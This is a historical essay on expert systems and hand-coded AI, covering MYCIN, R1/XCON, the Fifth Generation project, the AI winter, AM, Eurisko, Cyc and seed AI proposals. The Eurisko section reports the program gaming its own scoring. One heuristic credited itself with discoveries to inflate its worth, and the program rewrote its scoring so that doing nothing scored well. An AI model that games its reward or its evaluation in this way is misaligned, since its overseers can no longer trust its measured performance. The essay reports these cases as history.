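*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) compared MYCIN with doctors on ten difficult cases of meningitis. A physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods chose the cases. MYCIN, five Stanford specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The researchers added the treatment each patient had actually received. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all 100 prescriptions without knowing who had written them, or that one prescriber was a computer.

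| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings, out of 80 | Cases acceptable to most evaluators, out of 10 | Cases where treatment missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated Stanford specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Average of the five specialists | 44.4 (55.5%) | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

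MYCIN beat the best specialist by only two ratings, and ten cases are too few to show that it was better, though they suggest that it was about as good as specialists at this task. It also prescribed more selectively than the patients' own doctors, who had used two or three drugs in eight cases, six of which needed only one drug or none. However, people had already examined the patients and decided what to put in the summaries. The evaluators rejected nearly half of the Stanford specialists' prescriptions, so anyone writing down expert knowledge must first decide which experts to believe.

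MYCIN never entered ordinary medical practice. Yu and colleagues left open whether doctors would accept it, how it would affect patients, what it would cost and what legal issues it would raise. It also had practical limits. It ran on a shared research computer with no connection to hospital records, so doctors had to type in answers to a long series of questions, and it covered only a few kinds of infection. It also needed constant upkeep. Yu and colleagues credited its score partly to frequent updates, which included treatments too new for any textbook, and it would have lost that advantage once the updates stopped.

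### R1 at Digital Equipment

R1, later known as XCON, did become part of a company's daily work. Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) let customers choose the parts of their computers, so most of the systems it sold were unique. Someone had to check each order for missing parts and work out where everything went. DEC had tried several times to automate this with conventional programs and failed. John McDermott, in *The Formative Years* (1981), describes how he built R1 at Carnegie Mellon University to do it. (He is not the Drew McDermott who criticized logical AI.)

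A typical R1 rule had eight conditions. It made R1 check the panel space next if, among other things, R1 was placing a certain kind of module, enough slots were free and the module had no panel space yet. Configuring an order took about 1,000 steps, with an average of three possible paths at each, so a blind search would face 3¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁴⁷⁷, sequences. R1 avoided this combinatorial explosion with almost no searching, because its written rules contained enough knowledge of this one task to pick a suitable action at every step.

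| Date | Rules | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 | Prototype for simple orders |
| September 1979 | 750 | Version for complex orders |
| June 1980 | 500 | After a complete rewrite |
| December 1980 | 850 | New abilities and corrections |
| About 1987 | 6,200 | After seven years of use |

The first usable version of R1 took less than one person-year to build. In a formal trial on 50 orders in late 1979, it made 12 mistakes, all easy to fix, and DEC expected that it would soon configure at least 90 per cent of orders correctly. But between May and December 1980, factory staff filed problem reports on about 40 per cent of orders. The reports were split fairly evenly among five classes, and three of these were real faults in R1's rules or its data about parts, which implies faults in roughly 24 per cent of orders. The other reports came from mistakes in entering orders or from staff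 who had misunderstood correct results.

R1 later became much more accurate, but the work of maintaining it grew. Wright (1993) reports DEC's estimate that 40 to 50 per cent of its product knowledge changed each year, and calls keeping the rules current and consistent the most serious drawback. If half of 6,200 rules change in a year of 250 working days, people have to revise about 12 a day. DEC eventually developed a new rule language to make maintenance easier.

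Estimates of R1's savings vary widely. One is $40 million over six years, or less than $7 million a year, while another is $25 million a year. Even the lower figure would have paid for a sizeable maintenance team.

### The knowledge-acquisition bottleneck

Extracting what experts know and writing it down as rules is slow and expensive, a problem known as the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck. In April 1979 John McDermott guessed that R1 already had half the knowledge it needed, but five months later it had three times as many rules. Handling special situations had taken twice as many rules as the basic task. Bar-Hillel had expected a similar problem in machine translation.

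The experts noticed what R1 lacked only when they saw it make a mistake, as Bobrow and Stefik found with their own programs. For two parts of the task, the experts swore they had already supplied all the relevant knowledge, so John McDermott wrote those parts as fixed procedures. The experts were wrong, and he had to replace the procedures with rules.

DEC had also misjudged what the factory needed. R1 added missing parts to incomplete orders, which was one of the main reasons for building it. But a factory manager complained that this made R1's plans useless for assembly, because the factory normally built what it could from the parts ordered and asked the customer about the rest. The programmers had to make R1 configure each incomplete order twice, once with the missing parts and once without.

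Maintenance limits how much knowledge a team can keep current. Suppose one person can write or revise 750 rules a year, the rate for the first version of R1, and half the rules change each year. Each maintainer can then look after 1,500 rules, so a million rules would require about 670 people permanently. That estimate is probably too low, because changing a rule is harder when thousands of others may interact with it. But facts about cups change much less often than DEC's catalogue did, so for everyday knowledge the main work is more likely to be finding and writing the facts in the first place.

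John McDermott also admitted to some luck in his choice of task. He had nearly begun with DEC's PDP-11 computers, which had more than ten times as many parts and looser rules for combining them. He thought that if he had, DEC would probably never have adopted R1.

### Brittleness

Brittleness is a program's tendency to fail abruptly on cases just outside those its authors foresaw. McCarthy pointed out in 1984 that if a doctor told MYCIN a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, it would recommend two weeks of an antibiotic and nothing else. The drug would probably kill the bacteria, but the patient would die of fluid loss first. MYCIN had rules about organisms and drugs but no general knowledge of what keeps a person alive.

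Brittleness matters less when a competent person checks the advice, because a doctor would notice the omission. An AGI would have to notice such omissions itself. More rules about cholera would fix this case, but the programmers would still have to foresee the next one. Lenat concluded that expert systems lacked common sense, and he started Cyc to provide it.

### Japan's Fifth Generation project

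In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began a ten-year project to build computers designed for logical reasoning. It called them the fifth generation because earlier computers were grouped into four generations, each based on a newer kind of electronic component. A new institute, ICOT, led the work under Kazuhiro Fuchi.

ICOT's main engineering goal was a machine with many processors working in parallel that could make between 100 million and a billion logical inferences a second, thousands of times as many as existing computers could. It also planned a programming language based on logic and an operating system for the machine. The planners had gone further in 1981, describing computers that would hold conversations, translate languages and interpret pictures. The press often reported these larger promises as though Japan were about to keep them. Feigenbaum and the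 writer Pamela McCorduck published a book in 1983 warning Americans that Japan might come to dominate computing.

Other governments responded with their own programmes. The US military research agency DARPA launched its Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983 and had spent $100 million on it by 1985. Britain set up the £350 million Alvey programme ten years after the Lighthill report damaged confidence in AI there.

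Early accounts put the Fifth Generation budget at $850 million, but the government eventually spent about 54 billion yen, or a little over $400 million at 1992 exchange rates. By then ICOT had built several parallel machines, the largest with 512 processors, and had written the language, the operating system and experimental programs for legal reasoning and theorem proving. It had largely done the engineering it set out to do, but had no commercially successful computer and nothing close to the conversational machine of the 1981 plan. Meanwhile, ordinary workstations had become so fast that few customers had a reason to buy special hardware for logic.

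Faster inference could not have solved the main problem. The combinatorial explosion soon cancels any gain in speed, and a faster machine doesn't supply the knowledge that let R1 avoid searching.

### The warning of 1984

At the 1984 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence in Austin, Drew McDermott introduced a panel on whether expectations had grown too high. According to the transcript, printed as *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985), he warned of an "AI Winter", a term he attributed to "some". Later accounts credit the warning to various people, including Marvin Minsky of MIT, who was not on the panel, and John McDermott, who argued against it.

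In his worst case, within five years DARPA's programme would collapse, Japan would abandon computing research, every start-up would fail and researchers would rename their projects to get money. He thought even a milder version of this unlikely. Roger Schank, a colleague at Yale who had founded AI companies, was more worried. Large firms were setting up AI groups whose members had barely studied the subject, and he expected the firms' executives to complain to the government when the results disappointed them. He also described a property developer who believed that expert systems already contained everything a person knows. Schank had once thought he could solve his own research problems in ten years. After those ten years had passed, he said that even fifty might not be enough.

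B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University expected a milder "AI dusk". He criticized the belief that running 30,000 rules instead of a few hundred would solve the remaining problems, because researchers still had only weak theories of what knowledge is and how to use it. John McDermott doubted that disappointed customers would withdraw their support. He argued that they would become better informed, as long as some systems were useful. When someone in the audience asked for successful systems other than R1, he named several but said he didn't know how much money they saved. Ronald Ohlander of DARPA predicted a shake-out among companies but thought government funding would continue and probably grow.

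### The AI winter

Ohlander was right about the companies. The market for Lisp machines, expensive computers designed for the main AI programming language, collapsed in 1987, and most of the specialist Lisp companies had failed by the early 1990s. Texas Instruments left the field, and many firms abandoned their expert systems. But Ohlander was wrong about his own agency, DARPA. Jack Schwartz took charge of its computing office in 1987, dismissed expert systems as "clever programming" and cut AI funding heavily.

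This was close to Drew McDermott's worst case, except that Japan funded its project to the end and some American projects survived. One of them was DART, a program that helped plan military transport in the 1991 Gulf War. DARPA said DART repaid everything the agency had invested in AI over three decades.

The AI winter is weaker evidence against hand-coding than people often assume. Lisp machines lost their market mainly because cheaper general-purpose computers could run the same programs, and investors can abandon a sound method when its promoters have promised too much. R1's maintenance record is better evidence, because R1 worked and its owner wanted to keep it.

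Defenders of expert systems can fairly say that the technique outlived the industry. Banks, insurers and tax offices still use programs that apply written rules to individual cases, usually without calling them AI. A businessman from a large American company had told McDermott and colleagues in Austin that his group was already dropping the terms "AI" and "expert systems". Chandrasekaran noted that a company could also benefit from analysing its experts' work, because it might find that it needed only eighteen rules and no expert system.

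These successful systems each covered a narrow subject and left unusual cases to a person. Programmers could reuse much of the reasoning software in a new field. Stanford researchers removed MYCIN's medical rules to create EMYCIN, a general framework that others used for subjects such as lung disease. But each new field still needed its own rules, just as the General Problem Solver (GPS) had needed new tables for each puzzle.

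## Lenat's AM, Eurisko and Cyc

Douglas Lenat proposed that people write down everyday knowledge once, for every program to share, so that expert systems would be less brittle and each new one would take less work to build. He proposed this after building AM and Eurisko, two programs he had hoped would make discoveries from much less knowledge.

### How AM reached the prime numbers

Lenat wrote AM, the "Automated Mathematician", for the doctorate he finished at Stanford in 1976. He gave it about 250 heuristics and 115 concepts. The concepts came mostly from set theory, such as lists, equality and union, and did not include numbers. Each was a record with up to 25 slots, such as its definition, examples and "worth".

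AM worked from an agenda, a list of small tasks such as finding examples of one concept or generalizing another. Every task came with reasons for doing it, and each reason had a score. AM took the task with the highest total and applied the heuristics that fitted it. These could fill in a slot, create a new concept or add more tasks to the agenda. In simplified form, AM reached the primes as follows:

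1. It tested pairs of lists for equality and found that they were hardly ever equal. One heuristic recommended loosening any test that rarely succeeds. A looser test asks only whether two lists have the same length.
2. It replaced every element of a list with the same symbol, so that all lists of one length became identical. These standard lists served as the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on.
3. Operations on the lists gave it addition and multiplication. Reversing multiplication gave it an operation that finds a number's divisors.
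4. Another heuristic, which Lenat (1983) later stated as a general rule, recommended studying the inputs for which an interesting operation gives an extreme result. AM therefore collected numbers with very few divisors. Those with exactly two are the primes.

AM gave new concepts arbitrary labels. Lenat regularly interrupted the program to look at its results, and when he recognized a concept, he typed in its usual name. A reader who sees "prime numbers" on the printout can easily credit the program with recognizing a concept that Lenat recognized. Drew McDermott warned about this mistake in his discussion of "wishful mnemonics".

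Lenat reported in *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics* that AM rediscovered hundreds of common concepts in an hour, along with theorems such as the one that every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in only one way. It also arrived at Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. George Polya, one of Lenat's advisers, noticed that another of AM's patterns had once interested the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan. But many of AM's new concepts were worthless, such as an operation that checks whether x equals y and then inserts the answer, true or false, into z.

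After its early successes AM drifted back to elementary arithmetic, then printed a warning that no task on its agenda had a priority above 200. Lenat estimated that each discovery drew on about 24 heuristics and that each heuristic contributed to about 24 discoveries. If so, AM could make only about as many discoveries as it had heuristics, and it would run out after a few hundred discoveries. Lenat could revive it by writing more heuristics, but it soon stalled again.

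### What Lisp contributed

Lenat credited the heuristics with AM's discoveries, since he described the rest of the program as very simple. In 1984 Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna objected that nobody could check this. AM's real method of choosing tasks seemed more complicated than the one in Lenat's thesis, and some of the published rules were too vague to program. Under one rule, a certain kind of conjecture was interesting if it was "frequently used", with no definition of "frequently". Because Lenat had not published the code, other researchers could not remove a part of AM and see whether the discoveries stopped.

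Lenat and Brown, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, replied that some of these complaints came from misreading the thesis. They conceded that it contained real inconsistencies and that Lenat should have provided the code. Their own explanation of how AM worked damaged its reputation for creativity more than the critics had. AM stored each definition as a short program in the language Lisp, and made new concepts by changing these programs slightly. For example, a Lisp program that tests two lists for equality compares their first elements and then applies itself to the remaining elements. Removing the comparison leaves a program that tests whether the lists have the same length, which led AM to numbers. Another small change, removing the step that repeats the test on the remaining elements, leaves a program that tests only whether the first elements match, and this led nowhere.

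One good idea from two deletions is a remarkably high rate. Lenat and Brown's explanation was that Lisp fits elementary mathematics closely, so a small change to a useful Lisp function is likely to produce another useful one. By choosing Lisp, Lenat had unknowingly supplied some of the insight himself. He and Brown also realized that the code behind vague terms such as "similar to" contained much mathematical knowledge.

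Little research built on AM. Haase (1987) wrote in *Discovery Systems* that "no generation of automated super-mathematicians appeared." Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, considered AM a success for its novel behaviour but a methodological failure, because nobody had run follow-up experiments to find what caused its successes and failures. Lenat never released the code. According to Yuxi Liu's essay *Cyc* (2025), it turned up after his death in the backup files of Stanford's AI laboratory.

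### Eurisko and the trillion-credit fleet

If AM stalled because it lacked heuristics, the natural remedy was a program that could discover heuristics too. Lenat first tried making small changes to AM's heuristics, as AM had done with mathematical functions. Nearly all the results were useless, because the heuristics were long pieces of Lisp, and Lisp did not suit heuristics as well as it suited mathematics. So he designed a new language for Eurisko, in which dozens of slots held a heuristic's conditions, actions and other properties. Changing one slot usually produced another heuristic that made sense. When a heuristic did well, Eurisko also raised the worth of the heuristic that had created it.

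Lenat tried Eurisko on eight subjects, including set theory and the design of computer chips, but it became famous for a war game. In July 1981 he entered Eurisko in a tournament where each player designed a fleet of up to 100 spaceships on a budget of a trillion imaginary credits. A ship had about 50 settings with roughly ten values each, which allowed around 10⁵⁰ designs. Eurisko fought simulated battles overnight, and in the mornings Lenat deleted bad heuristics and added good ones.

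Most other players brought about 20 large ships. Eurisko's fleet had 96, of which 75 were slow, heavily armoured and armed with many small weapons. In a typical round, Eurisko lost 15 ships and the opponent lost five. At that rate the opponent would have nothing left after four rounds, while Eurisko would have 36 ships, so most opponents soon resigned. The organizers changed the rules for 1982, and Eurisko won again.

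Lenat gave himself 60 per cent of the credit for the first win and Eurisko 40 per cent. A human player had also reached the 1981 final with a very similar fleet, so a person could come up with the design. Still, the result shows that a program could search a large, strange set of possibilities with heuristics it had partly written. Singularitarians later admired Eurisko as an early example of a self-improving program.

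Eurisko's self-improvement often went wrong. Lenat found that one new heuristic had risen almost to the maximum worth by adding its own name to the list of discoverers of any valuable conjecture. He had to put some code where the program could not change it. On some nights Eurisko changed its scoring so that avoiding errors counted as much as making discoveries, and then did nothing until morning.

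Eurisko eventually stalled as well. Its heuristics for producing heuristics stopped being useful after a dozen or so uses. Lenat concluded that 100 hand-written heuristics might yield 1,000 discoveries, and that 100 heuristics about heuristics might yield 10,000, but that every such program would eventually stall. He thought people avoid this because they can draw analogies from their enormous everyday knowledge, as when a doctor thinks of surrounding an infection the way an army surrounds an enemy. Lenat lost faith in starting a program with a little knowledge and having it discover the rest, but he never lost faith in hand-coding. He thought AM and Eurisko had failed because people had written too little knowledge into them.

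### How Cyc answers a question

In WIRED's *CYC-O* (1994), Lenat recalled noticing around 1983 that almost every branch of AI was hitting "the same brick wall", the lack of common sense. He began Cyc the next year at MCC, a research consortium in Texas that American companies had formed in response to Japan's Fifth Generation project. In 1995 the group became a company, Cycorp.

Lenat's staff first encoded encyclopedia articles, then decided to write down what encyclopedias leave out because every reader knows it. They found such facts by looking for places where a writer relied on the reader's knowledge. For example, a reader told that someone led a horse into a barn "while its head was still wet" knows that "its" refers to the horse, but would take "its roof" to mean the barn's. The staff then recorded that horses have heads and barns have roofs, and generalized each statement as far as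 it remained normally true, for example to "animals have heads".

Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, explain the reasoning with an example. A person sees their daughter take her first step. Is that person smiling? Cyc needs six everyday statements:

- A person's daughter is one of their children.
- People love their children.
- A first step is a significant accomplishment.
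- Someone who sees an event knows what happened and who did it.
- Learning that someone you love has accomplished something significant makes you happy.
- People smile when something makes them happy.

Staff write each statement in a logical language called CycL. In ordinary logical notation, the second is

∀x ∀y ((person(x) ∧ parent(x, y)) ⇒ loves(x, y))

which means that for any x and y, if x is a person and a parent of y, then x loves y. To answer the question, the program assumes that the person is not smiling and combines statements two at a time. The first two give "people love their daughters", so this person loves this daughter. After about half a dozen more steps the program derives a contradiction. It therefore rejects the assumption, and it can print the whole chain of steps as its explanation.

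Since each statement is only normally true, the result is a strong argument, not a proof. Lenat and Marcus admit that long chains can go wrong, and write that Cyc often produces arguments of a hundred steps. If each step independently had a 1 per cent chance of failing, a hundred-step argument would hold only 37 per cent of the time. When arguments conflict, further rules choose between them. In Lenat and Marcus's example, most Spaniards speak mainly Spanish at home, but most people in Vitoria speak mainly Basque. For a Spaniard who lives in Vitoria, Cyc prefers the more specific argument and concludes that the person speaks mainly Basque. Cyc's staff supplied these preferences, as Hanks and McDermott had complained somebody must always do.

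Statements in Cyc also belong to contexts. "There are Jedi" can be true in the *Star Wars* context and false in the real-world context without contradiction. Cyc has about 10,000 named contexts, and a context can inherit statements from more general ones. Contexts are a practical answer to Hewitt's objection about contradictions in large bodies of knowledge, but they make the knowledge harder to write because someone has to decide where each statement holds.

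### The modules that do the reasoning

A general theorem prover could in principle answer any question whose answer follows from Cyc's statements, but it is far too slow. Cyc therefore relies on more than 1,100 special modules, up from 20 in 1989. One handles relations such as "is located in". To establish that Austin is in the Milky Way, a theorem prover might have to follow dozens of links, from city to state to country and so on. The module stores the results of all these chains in advance and looks up the answer. Other modules solve quadratic equations or balance chemical equations.

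Lenat wrote in a footnote that Cyc had sent more than a million consecutive queries to its general prover as a last resort, and that the prover had run out of time on every one. Cycorp had quietly switched the prover off about ten years earlier, and the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a little faster.

People had to write Cyc's methods of reasoning as well as its knowledge. When Cyc was too slow for a customer, the staff showed its reasoning to human experts and asked how they avoided so many steps. The staff often turned the answer into a new module. The knowledge-acquisition bottleneck therefore applies to reasoning too, and it limits how useful Cyc's general knowledge is in a field for which nobody has yet written a fast method.

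A well-chosen general statement can still replace millions of specific ones. Recording that a moose is not a mouse, that a mouse is not an oak and so on for the 10,000 most common kinds of living thing would take about 50 million statements, one for each pair. Cyc's staff instead pointed Cyc to the standard biological classification and added one rule, that two groups have no members in common unless one includes the other. Counting the facts people know, as Bar-Hillel did, therefore exaggerates how many facts someone would have to write.

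### What 2,000 person-years paid for

Lenat compared the early work to priming a pump. People would enter knowledge by hand only until Cyc had enough to make sense of ordinary text. It would then learn by reading and by talking to people, and once it had caught up with human knowledge, it would run experiments of its own.

In 1985 Lenat and his colleagues estimated that encoding about 30,000 encyclopedia articles would take 150 person-years. A year later, he estimated that Cyc would require at least 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years.

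| | 1986 estimate | Reported outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | At least 1,000 person-years | About 2,000 person-years |
| Written knowledge | At least 250,000 rules | 24 to 30 million assertions |
| Cost | Not given | About $200 million |

The 2,000 person-years of labour were about twice the estimate and two-thirds of Turing's figure for writing a program that could play his imitation game. The total covers programmers as well as the people who wrote the knowledge. It probably also includes a good deal of work for customers, since Lenat said in 2005 that perhaps half the company's funding moved it in the direction it needed to go. Liu's cost of $200 million is the same 2,000 person-years converted to dollars at about $100,000 each, so it is not independent evidence of the size of the effort.

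The second row compares different things. A rule, such as "people love their children", covers many cases. An "assertion" in Cyc is any statement in its knowledge base, either a rule like that or a single fact, such as that Manitoba is a Canadian province. Lenat and Marcus say almost all the assertions are general rules of thumb, and that Cyc looks up most specific facts elsewhere. But Cycorp also entered knowledge for particular customers. Lenat said a project for the Cleveland Clinic, an American hospital, had needed 120,000 new assertions, half a per cent of the total. That implies a total of 24 million, while the figure of 30 million comes from an article he published in 2022.

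Even the meaning of "hand-written" is uncertain. In *CYC*, Lenat (1995) counted about a million axioms made by hand over 100 person-years, leaving out millions more that the program had inferred and stored. Around 1990, the staff needed about 80 minutes to find, write and test one rule. At that speed, Cyc's later total of 30 million assertions would take 40 million hours, or 20,000 person-years. The reported labour allows only eight minutes per assertion, even if the staff did nothing else. Either the later assertions were much simpler or software did much of the writing. Lenat and Marcus mention tools that sped up the work, but say that staff still checked every axiom by hand. Outsiders can't tell how much of the thirtyfold growth since 1995 was common sense.

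### The forecasts

Liu collected Lenat's forecasts from four decades of papers, talks and press reports:

| Made in | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | Staff would encode 30,000 encyclopedia articles by 1993 | They changed the plan and, around 1990, rewrote much of the system |
| 1989–1990 | Cyc would be ready to learn for itself by 1995, and by about 2000 nobody would consider having a computer without it | Neither came true |
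| 1995 | Cyc would start learning by reading and discovery within ten years | Staff were still checking every entry in 2023 |
| 1997–1998 | A generally intelligent program would arrive by 2020 or 2025 | Cyc did not become one |
| 2001 | With the public's help, Cyc would have 100 million assertions by 2007 and all human knowledge by 2011 | It had about 30 million in 2022, and Cycorp had withdrawn the free version in 2017 |
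| 2015 | Cyc had 95 per cent of what it needed to start learning | Liu found no sign in 2025 that it had started |

In MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016), Lenat said a new push to sell Cyc was partly due to its "doneness". He said most of what remained to add concerned particular fields, such as finance or cancer medicine.

Estimates of how much Cyc had to know before it could begin learning also changed. Around 1990, Lenat's team reckoned that a million assertions were 0.1 per cent of common sense and that Cyc would need between 10 and 50 per cent, or 100 to 500 million assertions. A 1991 report put the threshold at 10 million facts. In 2015 Lenat thought 15 million assertions were 95 per cent of what he needed. Better generalizations may explain part of the fall, since one good rule can replace thousands of entries. But the changing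 threshold makes the central claim very hard to refute, because anyone can say after each failure that Cyc needs more knowledge.

### Why Cyc did not learn by reading

To learn from an English sentence, Cyc has to turn it into CycL. The reverse is fairly easy, because templates can produce stiff but readable English. In 2006, one of Cycorp's systems for translating sentences into CycL was right about half the time. A system this inaccurate would fill the knowledge base with errors unless people checked everything, so the work would remain manual.

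Lenat argued that reading is hard for a program because understanding a sentence takes common sense, and a program can learn only at the edges of what it already knows. He dismissed neural networks as an attempt to get a "free lunch". But by 2023 he and Marcus conceded that ChatGPT conversed better than Cyc, and they proposed using trained models to translate English into CycL. They had asked GPT-3, an earlier model from OpenAI, to translate a question about whether someone had touched a blue object in Paris on a certain date. The result looked impressive at first, but they noticed that it made the date, not the person, the subject of "touched". They still thought it might be easier for Cyc to start from such a garbled version than from English alone.

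Liu points out that this fits badly with Lenat's earlier view. If translating English into CycL takes common sense, and a network trained from scratch can't acquire any, then trained models should be useless for the job. Lenat could answer that a rough translator needs only part of the understanding and that Cyc would supply the rest. But trained models have since become far better at reading without a hand-written base, which is strong evidence against his claim about how learning must begin. They needed enormous amounts of text and computing power, but nobody had to write their knowledge in logic.

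Lenat and Marcus also argued that text leaves out the most basic facts. Hardly anyone writes that people believe cats can breathe, and ChatGPT had given the wrong answer when asked whether Vladimir Putin believes it. Models trained since then usually get such questions right. They can learn an unstated fact from its consequences, for instance from stories about cats that choke or drown.

### Whether Cyc failed

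Liu concludes that Cyc failed as a route to general intelligence and that its commercial uses resemble ordinary database and expert-system work. The essay is openly polemical in places, and parts of it rely on anonymous comments by former employees, which Liu warns are unverified. Some of them said that hand-built algorithms produced much of what customers took for common-sense reasoning. The case against the forecasts does not depend on these comments, because Lenat's last paper describes a system into which people were still entering knowledge by hand.

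Cyc's defenders mostly don't address whether it was getting closer to learning for itself. Marcus's *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023* quotes Ken Forbus, an AI researcher at Northwestern University, who said Cyc had shown that representation and reasoning can scale to cover significant portions of common sense. Forbus added that industry has databases with billions of facts, but Cyc can express more of the range of human thought than any of them. His own group had used its representations for decades. This is good evidence that Cyc was useful to some researchers, but not that it was coming closer to learning for itself. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, agreed with Lenat that an AI needs a great deal of knowledge about the world, but saw Cyc as a magnificent experiment that showed the need to go beyond logic alone.

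Lenat and Marcus make the best case for Cyc as one part of a larger system. Cyc can show every step of an argument and the source of each fact, which matters in medicine and other fields where mistakes can do serious harm. In one project with the Cleveland Clinic, researchers had found statistical links between genetic mutations and diseases, many of them spurious. Cyc looked for a chain of causes that could explain each link, such as a mutation that affects a protein and, ten steps later, weakens the bones. Some chains predicted other symptoms, which the researchers could check in patients' records. Lenat said that in the clinic's system for searching those records, 95 per cent of the assertions Cyc used had been in the knowledge base before the project began. If that figure is right, the general knowledge base saved a lot of work that a collection of separate expert systems could not have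 saved.

Few outsiders could test such claims. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) describes Cyc's reception outside Cycorp as lukewarm and suggests that Cyc's closed design may be the reason. Marcus himself and the computer scientist Ernest Davis wrote in 2015 that outsiders could hardly tell what the project had accomplished. Davis later asked Cycorp to show Cyc excelling at just one task of the company's choosing.

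Cyc has no published score on the standard public tests of common sense. Lenat often cited one of them, the Winograd schema challenge, as a mark of real understanding. It asks what a pronoun refers to in sentences that differ by a word. In one example, councillors refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence, or because "they" advocated it. Without a score, nobody can say how well Cyc would have done, fairly compare its common sense with that of a trained model, or say how often it is right about questions its builders did not choose.

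A score would need careful interpretation. If Cyc got the questions in English, it might fail because it translated them badly rather than because it lacked knowledge. If a person translated them into CycL first, that person would have to decide what "they" meant, which would answer the question for Cyc. A more useful experiment would have tested Cyc on the same new questions with a tenth, half and all of its assertions. Steady improvement would have supported Lenat's belief that Cyc needed more knowledge, while a levelling-off would have suggested that writing more assertions was a waste of effort. Cycorp has never published such a comparison.

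## Seed AI and OpenCog: plans to write a self-improving mind

Lenat turned from Eurisko to Cyc because he thought a self-improving program needed far more knowledge to start with. Yudkowsky thought the field had neglected one of its best ideas. In *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999), which he wrote at about twenty, he called Eurisko the best existing example of a seed AI, "or, for that matter, of any AI". He wanted people to write a better program of the same kind. It would start out less intelligent than a person, redesign itself to become more intelligent, then use the added intelligence to redesign itself again.

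Yudkowsky announced a design on a mailing list in *SITE: Coding A Transhuman AI* (Yudkowsky, 1998), alternatively titled "How to Build a Power in 3 Easy Steps and 35 Hard Steps". In the second version, *SITE: Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a* (Yudkowsky, 2000), he wrote that "the theory of general intelligence has arrived". Two months later he and his supporters founded the Singularity Institute to build the program.

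### What people were to write

Yudkowsky wanted the modules in his design to contain small pieces of program, or "codelets", for handling things like causality and similarity, rather than facts written down by people, as in Cyc. He explained this in *Re: Singularity?* (Yudkowsky, 1999), after a correspondent, Matt Gingell, told him that the design looked like classical AI, with modules full of knowledge. His model was the neuroscientist David Marr's account of vision, in which a series of programs extracts larger and larger features from an image, through an intermediate "2½-D" stage. Yudkowsky wrote in *Re: Eliezer's Seed AI concept* that a seed AI needed "2.5D code".

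He therefore proposed a "codic cortex", a sense for program code. *What is a codic cortex?* (Yudkowsky, 2000) describes it as detecting small features of a program first and then the larger patterns they form. People have no such sense, so he compared human programmers to blind painters.

*Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) divides a mind into five levels: code, senses, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. Programmers would write the code, the senses and the machinery for forming concepts, but the program would eventually learn the concepts themselves from what it sensed. It would combine concepts into thoughts and deliberate through sequences of thoughts.

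To show how much machinery a concept needs, he asked readers to picture a triangular light bulb. He suggested that something like this happens in less than a second:

1. The mind selects shape, rather than colour or line width, as the relevant part of "triangular".
2. A flat triangle conflicts with a solid bulb, so the mind tries related shapes and settles on a pyramid.
3. A glass pyramid would have sharp edges that could cut someone, so the mind rounds them off.

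A program that stores "light bulb" only as a label linked to other labels has no representation of the bulb's shape that it could change, for example by rounding the edges. Yudkowsky called networks of such labels "poisonous to AI research". He recalled Lenat saying that Cyc knew there was a thing called Cyc, and that Cyc was a computer, but didn't know that it was Cyc. Yudkowsky doubted that it even knew Cyc was a computer.

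He explained the trouble with collecting common sense by imagining researchers who don't know how addition works. They record individual sums in a table, such as two plus two makes four and twenty-one plus sixteen makes thirty-seven. Covering all pairs of 32-bit numbers would take 2³² × 2³² entries, or about 18 billion billion. In his scenario, volunteers join internet projects to supply the missing sums, and futurists blame the lack of progress on slow computers. An ordinary processor adds the bits by a short rule, so it doesn't need a table.

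Yudkowsky admitted that the analogy was partly unfair and did not prove that AI researchers had made the same mistake. The analogy works only if common sense, like addition, follows from an underlying process that people could write. He described at length what such a process would have to do, including combining concepts and learning new ones with feasible resources, but said much less about how to program it. Cyc's staff used short general rules in place of millions of entries, so the imaginary table exaggerates the weakness of their method.

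### How self-improvement was to begin

Yudkowsky (2001), in *Milestones for GISAI*, listed the stages of work on a design he called "General Intelligence and Seed AI". In outline, they were:

1. Programmers get the parts working separately, then make them produce a single "choreographed" thought, whose content the programmers have chosen in advance.
2. They write a few symbols by hand, such as "three billiard balls", and work up to "number".
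3. They delete the symbol for three billiard balls and put the program in a simulated world where it would be useful, to see whether the program forms it again.
4. They replace the fixed thoughts with templates that have blanks to fill in, then with rules that allow thoughts as varied as ordinary sentences.
5. The program's thoughts take over jobs that codelets used to do.
6. The program rewrites itself in machine code of its own design. After that, people mostly teach it.

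Heuristics that improve other heuristics, as in Eurisko, would run in the background throughout. Yudkowsky guessed that the program might be able to play tic-tac-toe while its thoughts still came from templates. In 2002 he added that a young seed AI would have to start by improving small parts of itself, using clear measures of success supplied by its programmers. But it would not get bored, so even a weak program might be useful for small improvements that people dislike making.

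Gingell pointed out that anyone who wrote a program able to improve itself in an open-ended way would already have solved the interesting part of the problem. Yudkowsky answered, "Precisely." In *Re: AI: This is how we do it* (Yudkowsky, 2002), he guessed that 80 per cent of the effort of building a seed AI would go into general intelligence, 10 per cent into self-improvement and 10 per cent into making it "Friendly", or safe.

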